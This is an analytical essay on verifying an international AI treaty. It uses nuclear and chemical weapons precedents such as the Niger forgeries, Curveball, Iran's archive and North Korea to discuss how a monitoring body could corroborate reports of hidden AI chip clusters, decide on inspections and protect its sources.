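Those papers had reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. In January 2003 a State Department analyst told colleagues that the purchase agreement was probably a hoax. An accompanying document, which bore the same supposed embassy stamps as the agreement, described a joint military campaign that included both Iraq and Iran, and he considered it an obvious forgery. The IAEA asked for information that month and received the documents in February. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*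 (2003), a memo declassified in 2019, records that the United States expressed concern about their veracity when it handed them over.

The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei's statement to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, explains how the agency tested documents that pointed to a uranium sale by Niger to Iraq. The agency put the allegation to both governments, which denied it. Iraq suggested that a visit to Niger by one of its officials in February 1999 may have given rise to the story. The agency then compared the form, contents and signatures of the documents with genuine letters from Niger's government. It concluded, and outside experts agreed, that the documents were not authentic.

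Spotting some of the mistakes required no access to secrets. According to *Niger Uranium, Some Background II* (2005), one document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, and another cited an outdated law. The CIA accepted the IAEA's finding within days. In April it recalled its three original reports after concluding that they were based on the forgeries.

Forged evidence should be disregarded, which returns the claim's probability to what it was before the forgery arrived. The claim may still be true. A British inquiry led by Lord Butler reported in 2004 that Britain had credible intelligence "from several different sources" that Iraqi officials had sought uranium in Niger in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*. ElBaradei had rejected only "these specific allegations" and promised to follow up any new evidence.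 But American search teams later found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. Outsiders also can't tell whether Butler's sources were independent, because Britain has not identified them.

### Curveball

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer sought asylum in Germany and told its intelligence service that he had helped to build biological weapons laboratories on lorries. The service shared his account with American military intelligence, which gave him the code name Curveball and circulated about 100 reports from him. German officials would not let the CIA interview him until 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq.

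Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, described the mobile laboratories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. The CIA material behind this claim relied mainly on information the agency had obtained indirectly from Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington. Powell cited four human sources. Four independent reports, each as strong as the engineer's in the invented case, would have raised a probability of 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent. But American military intelligence had labelled one of the three sources other than Curveball a fabricator in May 2002, and nobody had withdrawn his report.

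The desk questions would have raised doubts about Curveball. Investigators later found that he had lost his job in 1995, around the time he said the work on the laboratories began. Satellite images of one site showed a wall where he said the lorries drove in and out. Analysts supposed that Iraq had put it up to deceive the satellites, which meant that neither a wall nor a clear road could count against his story. UN inspectors visited the site a few days after Powell's speech, saw the wall, and found no trace of biological weapons. Curveball also had an obvious reason to impress the Germans, who were considering his asylum claim. In 2011 he admitted that he had lied, and said he had done it to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

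Some officials doubted Curveball before the war. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's spying operations, knew of "handling problems" with him but not that the assessment of Iraq's biological weapons depended so heavily on him. The agency's director and deputy director did not recall receiving the warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. A monitoring body could reduce this danger by listing, beside each conclusion, the reports essential to it. A warning about one source would then reach everyone relying on that source.

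*From Unreliable Sources* blames the error on analysts who believed trusted sources about something implausible. The presidential commission that investigated in 2005 thought instead that the analysts believed Curveball because he confirmed what they already expected. The commission's explanation is more convincing because Iraq had made biological weapons and hidden them from inspectors, so mobile laboratories were not implausible in 2000. The analysts' main failure was doing so little to find out whether Curveball would have told the same story if it were false.

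### The Iranian archive

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran. They took about 55,000 pages and a similar number of computer files on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, displayed the haul on television in April, and Israel shared material from it with the IAEA.

The agency had good reason to be careful. Israel was Iran's enemy, wanted the United States to abandon the 2015 nuclear deal, and could choose which documents to share. Iran called the archive a forgery, as it had called an earlier file on alleged weapons studies.

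The IAEA could check some of the material independently of Israel. In September 2018 Netanyahu publicly named another warehouse, at Turquzabad on the edge of Tehran. Iran had removed containers from the site by the time inspectors took environmental samples there in February 2019, but the samples contained particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. In 2020, after months of refusals, Iran let inspectors take samples at two other places, Varamin and Marivan, and those samples also contained uranium particles. Iran had razed a fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, many years earlier.

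A forger could write a memo about Varamin but would find it very difficult to put uranium there. The uranium particles were therefore independent evidence, even if a foreign service had told the inspectors where to look. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have contaminated Turquzabad but gave the agency no evidence of this. The particles showed only that uranium had been present. The claim that Iran had used it in work on a weapon also depended on documents and other information.

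In 2023 the agency stopped pressing Iran about Marivan, after Iran explained the particles in a way that inspectors considered possible. In its full assessment, dated 31 May 2025, the agency concluded that the other three places were part of an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. It also reported no credible sign that such a programme was still running.

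On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution cited Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. A government could therefore vote for it because of the samples and Iran's poor answers, even if it didn't trust everything in the archive.

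Iran and its supporters object that an international agency should not use documents stolen by a hostile state, because doing so encourages spying and the accused can't properly answer documents it has never been allowed to examine. A harder objection to answer is that, even if every document was genuine, Israel may have withheld others that made them look less incriminating, and samples can't show whether it did. The dates also matter, because the work in question had ended some twenty years before the Board's vote.

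The agency was still right to follow the lead, because otherwise it would probably never have found the uranium. But a monitoring body that accepts stolen documents should say which of its conclusions it could support without them. That would help other governments understand what they were voting on, though it would not stop the supplier from using the vote for its own purposes.

### What could corroborate a report about AI

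Inspectors would have to confirm a report about AI chips mainly from records or from measurements made while the chips are running, because chips leave nothing like the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors can look for.

| Trace | What it could show about the warehouse | What might mislead the analyst | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and shipments | A buyer can't account for about 1,000 chips | Smuggling, resale, front companies | Years |
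| Power use | A steady load of about 1.5 megawatts since early May | Other industry, private generators, false meter readings | Years, if the utility keeps honest records |
| Cooling | New chillers, or heat leaving the building day and night | Other industry, or heat carried away by a river | The heat stops with the chips |
| Staff movements | AI or data-centre specialists have moved to the area | Ordinary changes of job | Months or years |
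| Computer logs | What the chips ran, and when | Deleted or invented entries | Until somebody erases them |

The absence of an expected trace is also evidence. In an invented example, a heat-sensing satellite would detect a running cluster of this size 90 per cent of the time, and would detect similar heat from 20 per cent of ordinary industrial buildings. If it finds heat at the warehouse, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 and the probability rises from 11 to 35 per cent. If it finds none, the ratio is one-eighth and the probability falls from 11 to 1.5 per cent.

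*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six kinds of evidence that it considers largely independent. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The paper argues that each kind, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own.

That claim covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, which is much more than 1,000 chips for three weeks. The technical methods also work only where the body has access to the chips. They would be very useful for checking a report about a forbidden run in a declared data centre, since the sensors might show more computing than the operator had admitted. A hidden warehouse would have no sensors, though inspectors might find chips missing from a site elsewhere. According to the paper,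 violators will probably also be able to get round the technical methods until researchers have made much more progress on them.

The methods that rely on people are available now, but they may be less independent of one another than they appear. One engineer could write to the body, drop a hint in an interview and confide in a friend who works for a foreign intelligence service. The analyst would then see evidence from a whistleblower, an interview and an intelligence agency, all of which came from the same engineer.

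Reports of small-scale research are much harder to corroborate. A server with eight H100s draws around 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports no known method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. It adds that researchers usually keep notes on their ideas and experiments, so a search of their computers may turn up records. The body would need some reason to search, though. Many ideas that work in small experiments also fail in large ones, so a team that wants to know whether its idea works at scale will eventually need more chips, but the body may have to wait a long time for that.

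A new model might also reveal the research if it performed much better than its declared training could explain. That would suggest that somebody had found a better method, but not who or where. Lie detectors wouldn't resolve this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff, although it suggests that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. An honest report about a few colleagues and one server may therefore stay near 11 per cent, because the analyst can't check anything that would change that figure much.

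### Forged documents and mass-produced reports

The Niger forger got a weekday wrong, an error a language model could easily have caught. AI tools can also imitate a ministry's letterhead, write a convincing equipment log or produce a photograph of server racks. A document without mistakes is therefore weaker evidence of authenticity than it was in 2003.

The body can still check a leaked document by comparing it with genuine records, but only if it can get those records. The IAEA could ask Niger for real letters because Niger was willing to help. To check a leaked memo from a secret AI project, the analyst might have to ask for records from the government he suspects.

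Some cameras now attach a cryptographic signature to each picture, which can show what device took it and whether anyone altered it afterwards. This would help with an image from an intelligence service that was willing to share the original. It is less suitable for an informant, because the signature might lead to the camera's owner, so the intake office would have to withhold the signature from the analyst. Someone could also use such a camera to photograph a fake image on a screen, and the picture would still carry a valid signature.

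Software that detects AI-written text is also of limited use. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of its inaccuracy: it had recognised only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. Newer detectors are better, but even a perfect one would not show whether a report is true, because an honest engineer may use a language model to translate her report or disguise her style, and someone else may write a false report without one.

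Physical checks are a better defence against a flood of false reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one true report arrives among 1,000 false ones, each about a different building. The heat check described above would leave about 200 of the false reports. A check of power records with the same error rates would reduce those to 40, and a similar check of equipment deliveries would reduce them to eight, which is a manageable number. But the true report would have only a 73 per cent chance of passing all three checks. A government that knew how the analyst sorted the reports could also name foundries and bakeries in its false reports, because they are hot and use a lot of power. The analyst should vary the checks and keep the rejected reports, so that he can look at them again if a new shipping record or a second informant points to one of the same addresses.

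## From a report to an inspection, and what the accused state is told

The analyst finishes by assigning the report a probability, such as the 11 per cent he gave the engineer's report of 1,000 chips in a textile warehouse. The monitoring body must then decide how to respond, and most of its options would alert the accused state.

### The possible responses

The mildest response is to keep watching. The body can order new satellite images, check the building's electricity use and wait for another report. The government running the warehouse learns nothing, but the training run carries on.

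The body can also ask whoever sent the report for more information. An intelligence service may know when its source last saw the chips, and the engineer can answer questions through her inbox. This takes a few days, and each exchange puts the source at slightly more risk.

Asking the accused state to explain is often the quickest way to clear up a mistake, since an honest government has good reason to answer properly. Under the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must acknowledge a query from another member within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The draft borrows this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification. In October 2021, 45 states used the Convention's version to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia responded with questions of its own. A query under the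 draft would also give a dishonest government five days' warning that it is under suspicion.

The body can inspect if the state's answer is unsatisfactory or if warning the state would be too risky. Neither version of the MIRI draft requires the Executive Council to ask for an explanation first. The IAEA normally vets outside information and then raises it with the state before asking for access. Under an Additional Protocol, it can ask for access first if it thinks a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Raising the matter first suits reactors better than chips, because chips are easier to move. A thousand H100s come in about 125 servers weighing roughly 16 tonnes in total, which a crew could unplug and load onto a lorry or two within a day. The body should therefore ask first about things that will still be there next week, such as purchase records or a new power line, and inspect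 first when the evidence could be driven away.

The last option is to refer the matter to a higher political authority. The IAEA's Board reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A referral would therefore achieve little against either country or, perhaps, their allies, as the Council's inaction over Syria's reactor suggests.

### When an inspection is worth its cost

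Let p be the probability of a violation, B the harm that an inspection would avert if the violation is real, and C the cost of inspecting. An inspection is worthwhile when p × B is greater than C, or

p > C ÷ B

C includes travel and wages, but also the diplomatic quarrel, the legitimate secrets inspectors might see, and the risk to the source. B should allow for the chance that inspectors arrive too late.

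Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 5 and B is 100. The threshold is then 5 per cent, so the 11 per cent probability based on the engineer's report justifies an inspection. If a heat-sensing satellite had found nothing, the probability would have been 1.5 per cent, which is too low to justify one.

The threshold rises if inspecting a building and finding it empty does extra damage, for example by making governments less willing to believe the next report. If F is that damage, the threshold becomes (C + F) ÷ (B + F). If F is 20, the threshold is 25 ÷ 120, or about 21 per cent. The body would then wait for more evidence, such as a satellite image showing heat that raised the probability to 35 per cent.

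Waiting may be worthwhile even when the report already justifies an inspection. Leaving F aside, inspecting the warehouse immediately has an expected value of 0.11 × 100 − 5 = 6. Suppose the body instead waits for a heat image and inspects only if it shows heat. With the satellite's error rates from the earlier example, there is about a 28 per cent chance that the image shows heat, and about a 10 per cent chance that it shows heat and the chips are there. If a short wait lowers B to 90, the expected value of waiting is about 7.5, so waiting is better. If the image takes a week and B falls to 70, the expected value is about 5.5, which is worse than inspecting immediately.

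People will disagree most about B. MIRI believes that superintelligence could kill everyone, so it might put B at 10,000. That lowers the threshold to 0.05 per cent, and almost any rumour would justify an inspection. A government that mainly wanted to limit AI-assisted hacking might put B at 50 and require a probability of at least 10 per cent.

### What an annual limit does

Both versions of the MIRI draft allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. When the body is likely to reach that limit, an inspection it uses now is one it can't use on a better report later. If L is the value of the inspection it gives up, the threshold becomes (C + L) ÷ B.

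Suppose the body receives 100 reports about one country in a year, each about a different building, with C at 5 and B at 100 again:

| Reports | Probability of a violation | Inspections with no limit | With a limit of 20 | With a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 25 | 11% | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violations at the inspected sites, on average | | 9.2 | 7.0 | 4.7 |

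With a limit of 20, the threshold rises from 5 to 11 per cent, and the engineer's report has a one in five chance of leading to an inspection. With a limit of 10, the threshold rises to 35 per cent, and inspectors don't visit her warehouse.

A limit would also let two governments agree on which 20 buildings to inspect without settling how dangerous AI is, provided that the possible harm was similar at each site. Even if they disagreed about B, they would rank these reports in the same order.

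The body wouldn't know in January what reports it would receive by December, so it would have to save some inspections for later and could use them more freely near the end of the year. A government could exploit this by sending false reports about its own empty buildings until the body had used up all 20 visits, and then starting its training run. The body should always keep a few inspections in reserve. The Council can also raise the limit, but under the November 2025 draft this takes consensus, so a Council member that was cheating could block the increase.

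### Who can order an inspection

| Procedure | Who decides | Time before inspectors get in |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's online treaty | A majority of the Executive Council | 24 hours |
| MIRI's November 2025 draft | All members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China | 24 hours |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The requesting state, unless three-quarters of the council vote against it | Up to about five days |
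| IAEA special inspection | The agency, after consulting the state and in agreement with it; the Board can call for access | No fixed deadline |
| IAEA visit under an Additional Protocol | The agency | 24 hours, or two hours at some sites that inspectors are already visiting |

The consensus rule in the November 2025 draft is flawed because it doesn't stop a member from voting on an inspection of its own territory, so China and the United States could each block inspections at home. The majority rule in *Article X* of the online treaty is better, but only if the council is large enough. On a two-member council, a majority requires both votes, so either member could still block an inspection.

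Scher and colleagues keep the decision in so few hands because they want the agreement to adapt quickly, and because they expect each power to rely on its own intelligence and on its inspectors inside the other's declared facilities. But those inspectors can't enter an undeclared warehouse, which is why a challenge inspection is needed.

Their draft also makes it easier to attack a suspected site than to inspect it. The American government might need China's consent to inspect a building in China, but a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, without the Council's approval. The member should usually try milder measures first, such as sanctions, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. If that review also requires consensus, the attacker can block any finding against itself.

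The simplest fix is to exclude the accused state from the vote. On a council of two, this would let each country inspect the other whenever it liked, up to 20 times a year. The United States and Russia accepted something similar under the New START treaty, which allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without a council's approval, although only at declared bases. Each council member would worry that the other would use inspections to look for secrets. The annual limit would restrict this, and each would know that the other could retaliate in kind.

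### Why nobody has used the chemical weapons procedure

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest rule in the table. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Yet no state has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997.

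Trust between governments doesn't explain this, since the United States has repeatedly accused other members, including Russia, Iran and Syria, of violating the Convention. Several reasons seem likely, though they are partly guesswork because diplomats rarely explain why they didn't do something.

A state that requests an inspection has to provide the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its sources. The inspectors might also find nothing, because the accused state has about five days to clean up between the first notice and the deadline for letting them in. The accused state could then claim that the OPCW had cleared it. It might also demand an inspection of the accuser in return, at a laboratory or base with legitimate secrets. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Other governments have noticed, and an American request to inspect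 a Russian site would draw awkward attention to the United States' own power to refuse.

The lack of precedent probably makes each of these problems worse. If a procedure has never been used, the first request to use it looks like an extraordinary accusation. A monitoring body could avoid this by holding a few challenge inspections in every major country each year from the start, at sites it chose partly at random. Officials would get used to them, and a visit would not imply that the government was under suspicion.

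Under an Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors can ask to visit a suspicious location without making a formal accusation. Baker finds that they investigate suspect sites much more often under these protocols than under the older agreements, because doing so is politically much easier.

### The IAEA's special inspections

Under the older agreements, the agency has to request a special inspection to visit an undeclared site that a state doesn't want it to see. It can request one if the state's information isn't adequate for its work. The agency and the state must then consult, and access requires the state's agreement. If they disagree, the dispute can go to arbitration, unless the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent" and calls on the state to provide it immediately.

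The agency has been reluctant to use this power. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a recorded conversation among former agency staff, one recalls that special inspections had fallen out of use because they implied that the state was under suspicion. The agency did request one in North Korea, but according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, it never requested one in Syria, even after the government refused further visits to the site of the bombed reactor.

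### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. On 4 May the government declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium. It said it had separated all the plutonium in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods, at a huge plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. The agency had greatly improved its methods after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme, and the North Koreans did not realise how much it could learn from the samples. By July the results no longer matched the declaration. The plutonium and the waste did not come from the same operation, and the analysis suggested that there had been several operations.

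Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, briefed the Security Council on the case (IAEA, 1993). He compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that didn't match, meaning that there had to be other plutonium and other waste somewhere. The samples couldn't show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Plutonium is easy to hide, since a few kilograms take up no more space than a fist. But separating a kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the agency looked for the waste.

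American intelligence helped the agency decide where to look. In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials visit two places. They concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other appeared to be a one-storey building where the army kept equipment, but satellite pictures from its construction showed that it had a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Pictures from that autumn showed that somebody had covered a second suspected waste site with earth, erased the road and planted trees. Its layout closely resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the inspectors already knew. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies the two suspected waste sites as Building 500 and the Old Waste Site.

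Blix first tried to get access without a formal demand. At talks in Vienna that began on 30 November, he asked for an informal visit with sampling, relying on an earlier invitation to see any site the agency wished. The North Korean minister said that taking samples on such a visit wouldn't be normal, but he didn't refuse. In January a senior delegation went to Pyongyang, and inspectors then spent nearly two weeks in discussions there, but neither group got access.

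North Korea said both sites were military. It also objected to the agency's use of third-party information, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that it could not ignore information about places that might resolve them. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. He named the two sites and attached a list of the main inconsistencies North Korea had to explain.

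Later that month the Board met in closed session, where agency experts presented the inconsistencies and the satellite pictures. The Board agreed, without a vote, to call for access. North Korea refused, citing a military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It accused agency officials of joining a hostile country's plot. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council.

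North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production, but the agreement postponed the dispute over its past nuclear activities. Inspectors never took the samples they had asked for at the two sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

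The American pictures mattered because the agency could combine them with its own measurements. A government that distrusted Washington could still see that the plutonium and the waste didn't match, and the pictures then suggested where the rest of the waste might be. An AI monitoring body would seldom have such measurements to combine with a report of a hidden warehouse. The procedure was also slow. Nearly seven months passed between the first inconsistencies and the formal request, enough time for nine three-week training runs.

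### Whether a state may refuse

Legal scholar Daniel Joyner argues in Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* that a state may lawfully refuse a special inspection. Even in an urgent case, the agreement lets the Board only "call upon" the state to act, which lawyers normally read as a request. He contrasts this with the chemical weapons rules, under which refusal is a breach.

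The Board took a different view in 1993, when it treated North Korea's refusal as a breach of several articles, including a general duty to cooperate. North Korea had also blocked ordinary inspections by then, so the case doesn't settle what would happen if a state refused only a special inspection. The Board's view fits the purpose of the agreements better, because a right to check for hidden material is of little use if the state can lawfully keep inspectors out. But Joyner's argument shows the trouble loose wording can cause. The MIRI drafts avoid this by stating that a country "must" grant access within 24 hours.

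A refusal is also evidence. Suppose that 80 per cent of governments hiding chips would refuse an inspection, and that 20 per cent of innocent governments would also refuse, to protect other secrets. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that the government is hiding chips from 11 to about 33 per cent. The ratio would be lower for a country with good reason to fear spying. The Belfer Center acknowledges that some states may refuse because they think Western powers have too much influence over the inspectors, even when they have nothing to hide.

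### The file on Iran's alleged weapons studies

An innocent state can answer a report about a building by letting inspectors in. Answering an accusation about work that ended years ago is much harder, especially if the accuser won't show the evidence. Iran faced accusations of this kind from 2005 to 2015.

In 2005 the United States showed the IAEA documents that reportedly came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. They appeared to describe three projects: converting uranium, testing high explosives and redesigning the nose of a missile to carry what might be a nuclear warhead. By 2011 the file contained more than 1,000 pages, and more than ten states had added information on purchases, travel and finances.

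The agency showed Iran some of the documents in 2008. It had received much of the material only in electronic form, and the states that supplied it had not allowed the agency to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries in a reply of more than 100 pages. It confirmed that some of the people and organisations in them were real and that it had worked on fast-acting detonators, but said the work was not for nuclear purposes.

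In 2009 the press reported that the IAEA was holding back information about Iran. The IAEA (2009) replied that its reports to the Board described all third-party information that it had vetted and corroborated and that the supplying state had authorised it to share with Iran. The agency also admitted that it had "limited means" of checking such information independently.

These conditions protect the accused to some extent, because the agency's reports shouldn't contain outside allegations that the accused isn't allowed to hear. But they also let the supplier control what the accused can answer. A government could clear the ten most damaging pages of a document for disclosure and withhold an eleventh that makes the other ten look innocent.

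In November 2011, Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, published a detailed account of the allegations. Hibbs calls this a calculated risk. The agency argued that the information was credible overall because it came from many independent sources and was consistent in its technical content, its dates and the people it named. The agency had also compared the information with its own findings, interviews and what Iran had acknowledged.

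This was a reasonable argument, but outsiders couldn't test much of it. Allies share intelligence, so information from more than ten states may have come from fewer independent sources. A careful forger would also have kept names and dates consistent. The case was strongest where it did not depend on foreign governments, as with Iran's own admission about the detonators.

The agency gave its final assessment in December 2015, after Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills, and it found no credible sign of such work after 2009. It also judged the uranium conversion design in the file to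 be technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had. The Board then closed the matter, though the archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 led to new questions.

The file was therefore right about the main point but unreliable in places, and Iran was penalized for all of it years before the agency had finished judging the evidence. According to Jenkins in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, the 2011 account helped persuade European governments to impose harsh sanctions.

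### The case for showing the accused everything

Jenkins was Britain's ambassador to the agency from 2001 to 2006. He cites two former agency officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who found that the agency had no established process for sharing intelligence with the accused state or with the Board. They recommend that the accusing state present its evidence to a council, as they say happens under the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties, and that the accused state be able to reply. In 2014 Russia's representative went further, saying that the agency should disclose where its outside information came from and defend its credibility in open discussion.

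One argument for disclosure is that a hostile government may invent evidence. Jenkins repeats a claim that German intelligence got the Iranian documents from a member of an exiled opposition group. He says there is no proof that anyone fabricated them, but he thinks it was reasonable to doubt them, since they contained unexplained anomalies and Iran never saw them in full.

Disclosure can also help the body judge whether an allegation is true, because the accused state often has records that would expose a forgery. The IAEA found that the Niger documents were fakes partly by comparing them with genuine letters from Niger's government. If it had been unable to put the allegation to Niger and Iraq, it might have taken longer to detect the forgery.

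### The case for secrecy

A government that sees the full evidence may be able to identify whoever supplied it, and intelligence services would then share less.

The accused state can also fit its story to what the body already knows. If it sees a report about the textile warehouse, it can admit to that site, call it an error and keep quiet about two others. In 1995, Iraq didn't know what Hussein Kamel would tell the UN, so it revealed more than it might have if inspectors had shown it a transcript.

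Early disclosure can also lead to the loss of physical evidence. In early 2012, the IAEA began pressing for access to a building at Parchin, a military site near Tehran, after reports that Iran had tested explosives there. Satellite pictures soon showed extensive work around the building. The agency did not get samples until September 2015, and it said the work had seriously undermined its ability to check what had happened.

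A state also needs a defendant's rights less than a person facing prison does. The Belfer Center points out that an inspection can readily test information about a specific location, and that an innocent state has an interest in allowing one. This argument is strong for a report about a warehouse but weak for a leaked memo about past research, because no visit could show that the research never took place. The body should therefore disclose more to the accused state when an inspection can't settle the question.

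### Compromises

A summary is the easiest compromise. The body could tell the government that it has credible information about some 1,000 undeclared chips at a particular address, without mentioning the engineer or quoting her. This is enough for an innocent state to respond, but it would not help the state show that a document was forged, because the errors that expose a forgery are usually in details the summary omits.

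A security-cleared representative of the accused state could look for those errors. British courts use lawyers in this role, called special advocates, who may see secret evidence but normally can't discuss it afterwards with the person they represent. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this arrangement can be fair only if the accused knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. A monitoring body could keep a list of lawyers and engineers from neutral countries and let the accused state choose from it. The representative might notice an impossible date or a chip that wasn't on sale at the time, but couldn't ask the ministry whether the official who supposedly signed the memo had ever worked there. Some intelligence services would also refuse to show the representative their material.

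The body could also treat the report only as a lead, as the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutors did with intelligence, and base any finding on what its inspectors saw. The accused state could examine all that evidence, and the body would never have to disclose the report. If the chips were gone by the time the inspectors arrived, the violator would probably escape a finding about them. The body could still penalise it for refusing or delaying the inspection, much as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea.

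These approaches work best together. A secret report should be enough for the body to ask a question or send inspectors, since an innocent state can recover from both, but it shouldn't be enough on its own for sanctions or the loss of AI hardware. For those penalties, the accused state should see the evidence the decision depends on, or at least have a representative who has seen it.

The November 2025 draft largely leaves open what an accused state is told. When the Executive Council helps to settle a dispute, it provides "appropriate information in its possession", but the draft doesn't say how much the accused may see. The draft does entitle the two leading powers to everything the body receives. If China were accused, it could therefore read the whole file against it, while a state such as Brazil might be shown only a small part of its own.

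### When the inspection itself exposes the source

The body can keep a report secret and still reveal who wrote it by acting on it. Suppose 200 people know about the textile warehouse, but only 15 know that managers have moved some of the chips to the boiler room. If the inspectors go straight to the boiler room, the government can narrow its suspects from 200 to 15.

The inspectors should therefore search the whole building in a fixed order, even if they know where the chips are. The request should name only the site. If the inspection comes the day after a meeting where six people learned about the move, the government will investigate those six first. The body can delay the inspection until more people know, if the training run will last long enough.

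The monitoring body can also visit other buildings as cover, though this protects the source less than one might expect. Suppose inspectors make 20 visits a year, five because of informants' reports and 15 to buildings chosen at random. If half of the reports are right and one random building in 1,000 contains hidden chips, the reports lead to an average of 2.5 discoveries a year and the random visits to 0.015. When inspectors find chips, the government can therefore be more than 99 per cent sure that an informant's report led them there.

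Cover visits work better if the body has its own reasons for them. If it chose the 15 buildings because of unexplained heat or power use, and one in ten contained chips, those visits would produce 1.5 discoveries a year. The government could then be only about 63 per cent sure that an informant had led to any particular discovery. The body could truthfully tell the government that it also selects sites using satellite images and electricity records. It should never invent a reason for a visit, since other governments would stop believing its explanations if they discovered the lie.

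All of these visits count toward the annual limit. With 15 cover visits, only five remain for following up informants' reports, although inspectors would also find some violations during the cover visits. A separate allowance for routine visits would avoid this trade-off, but states would have to accept more inspections in total.

When only a few people know that the site exists, any inspection will put all of them under suspicion. The body should tell the informant about this risk before it acts, and let her decide whether the inspection goes ahead. She may want to leave the country first, which could take longer than the training run.
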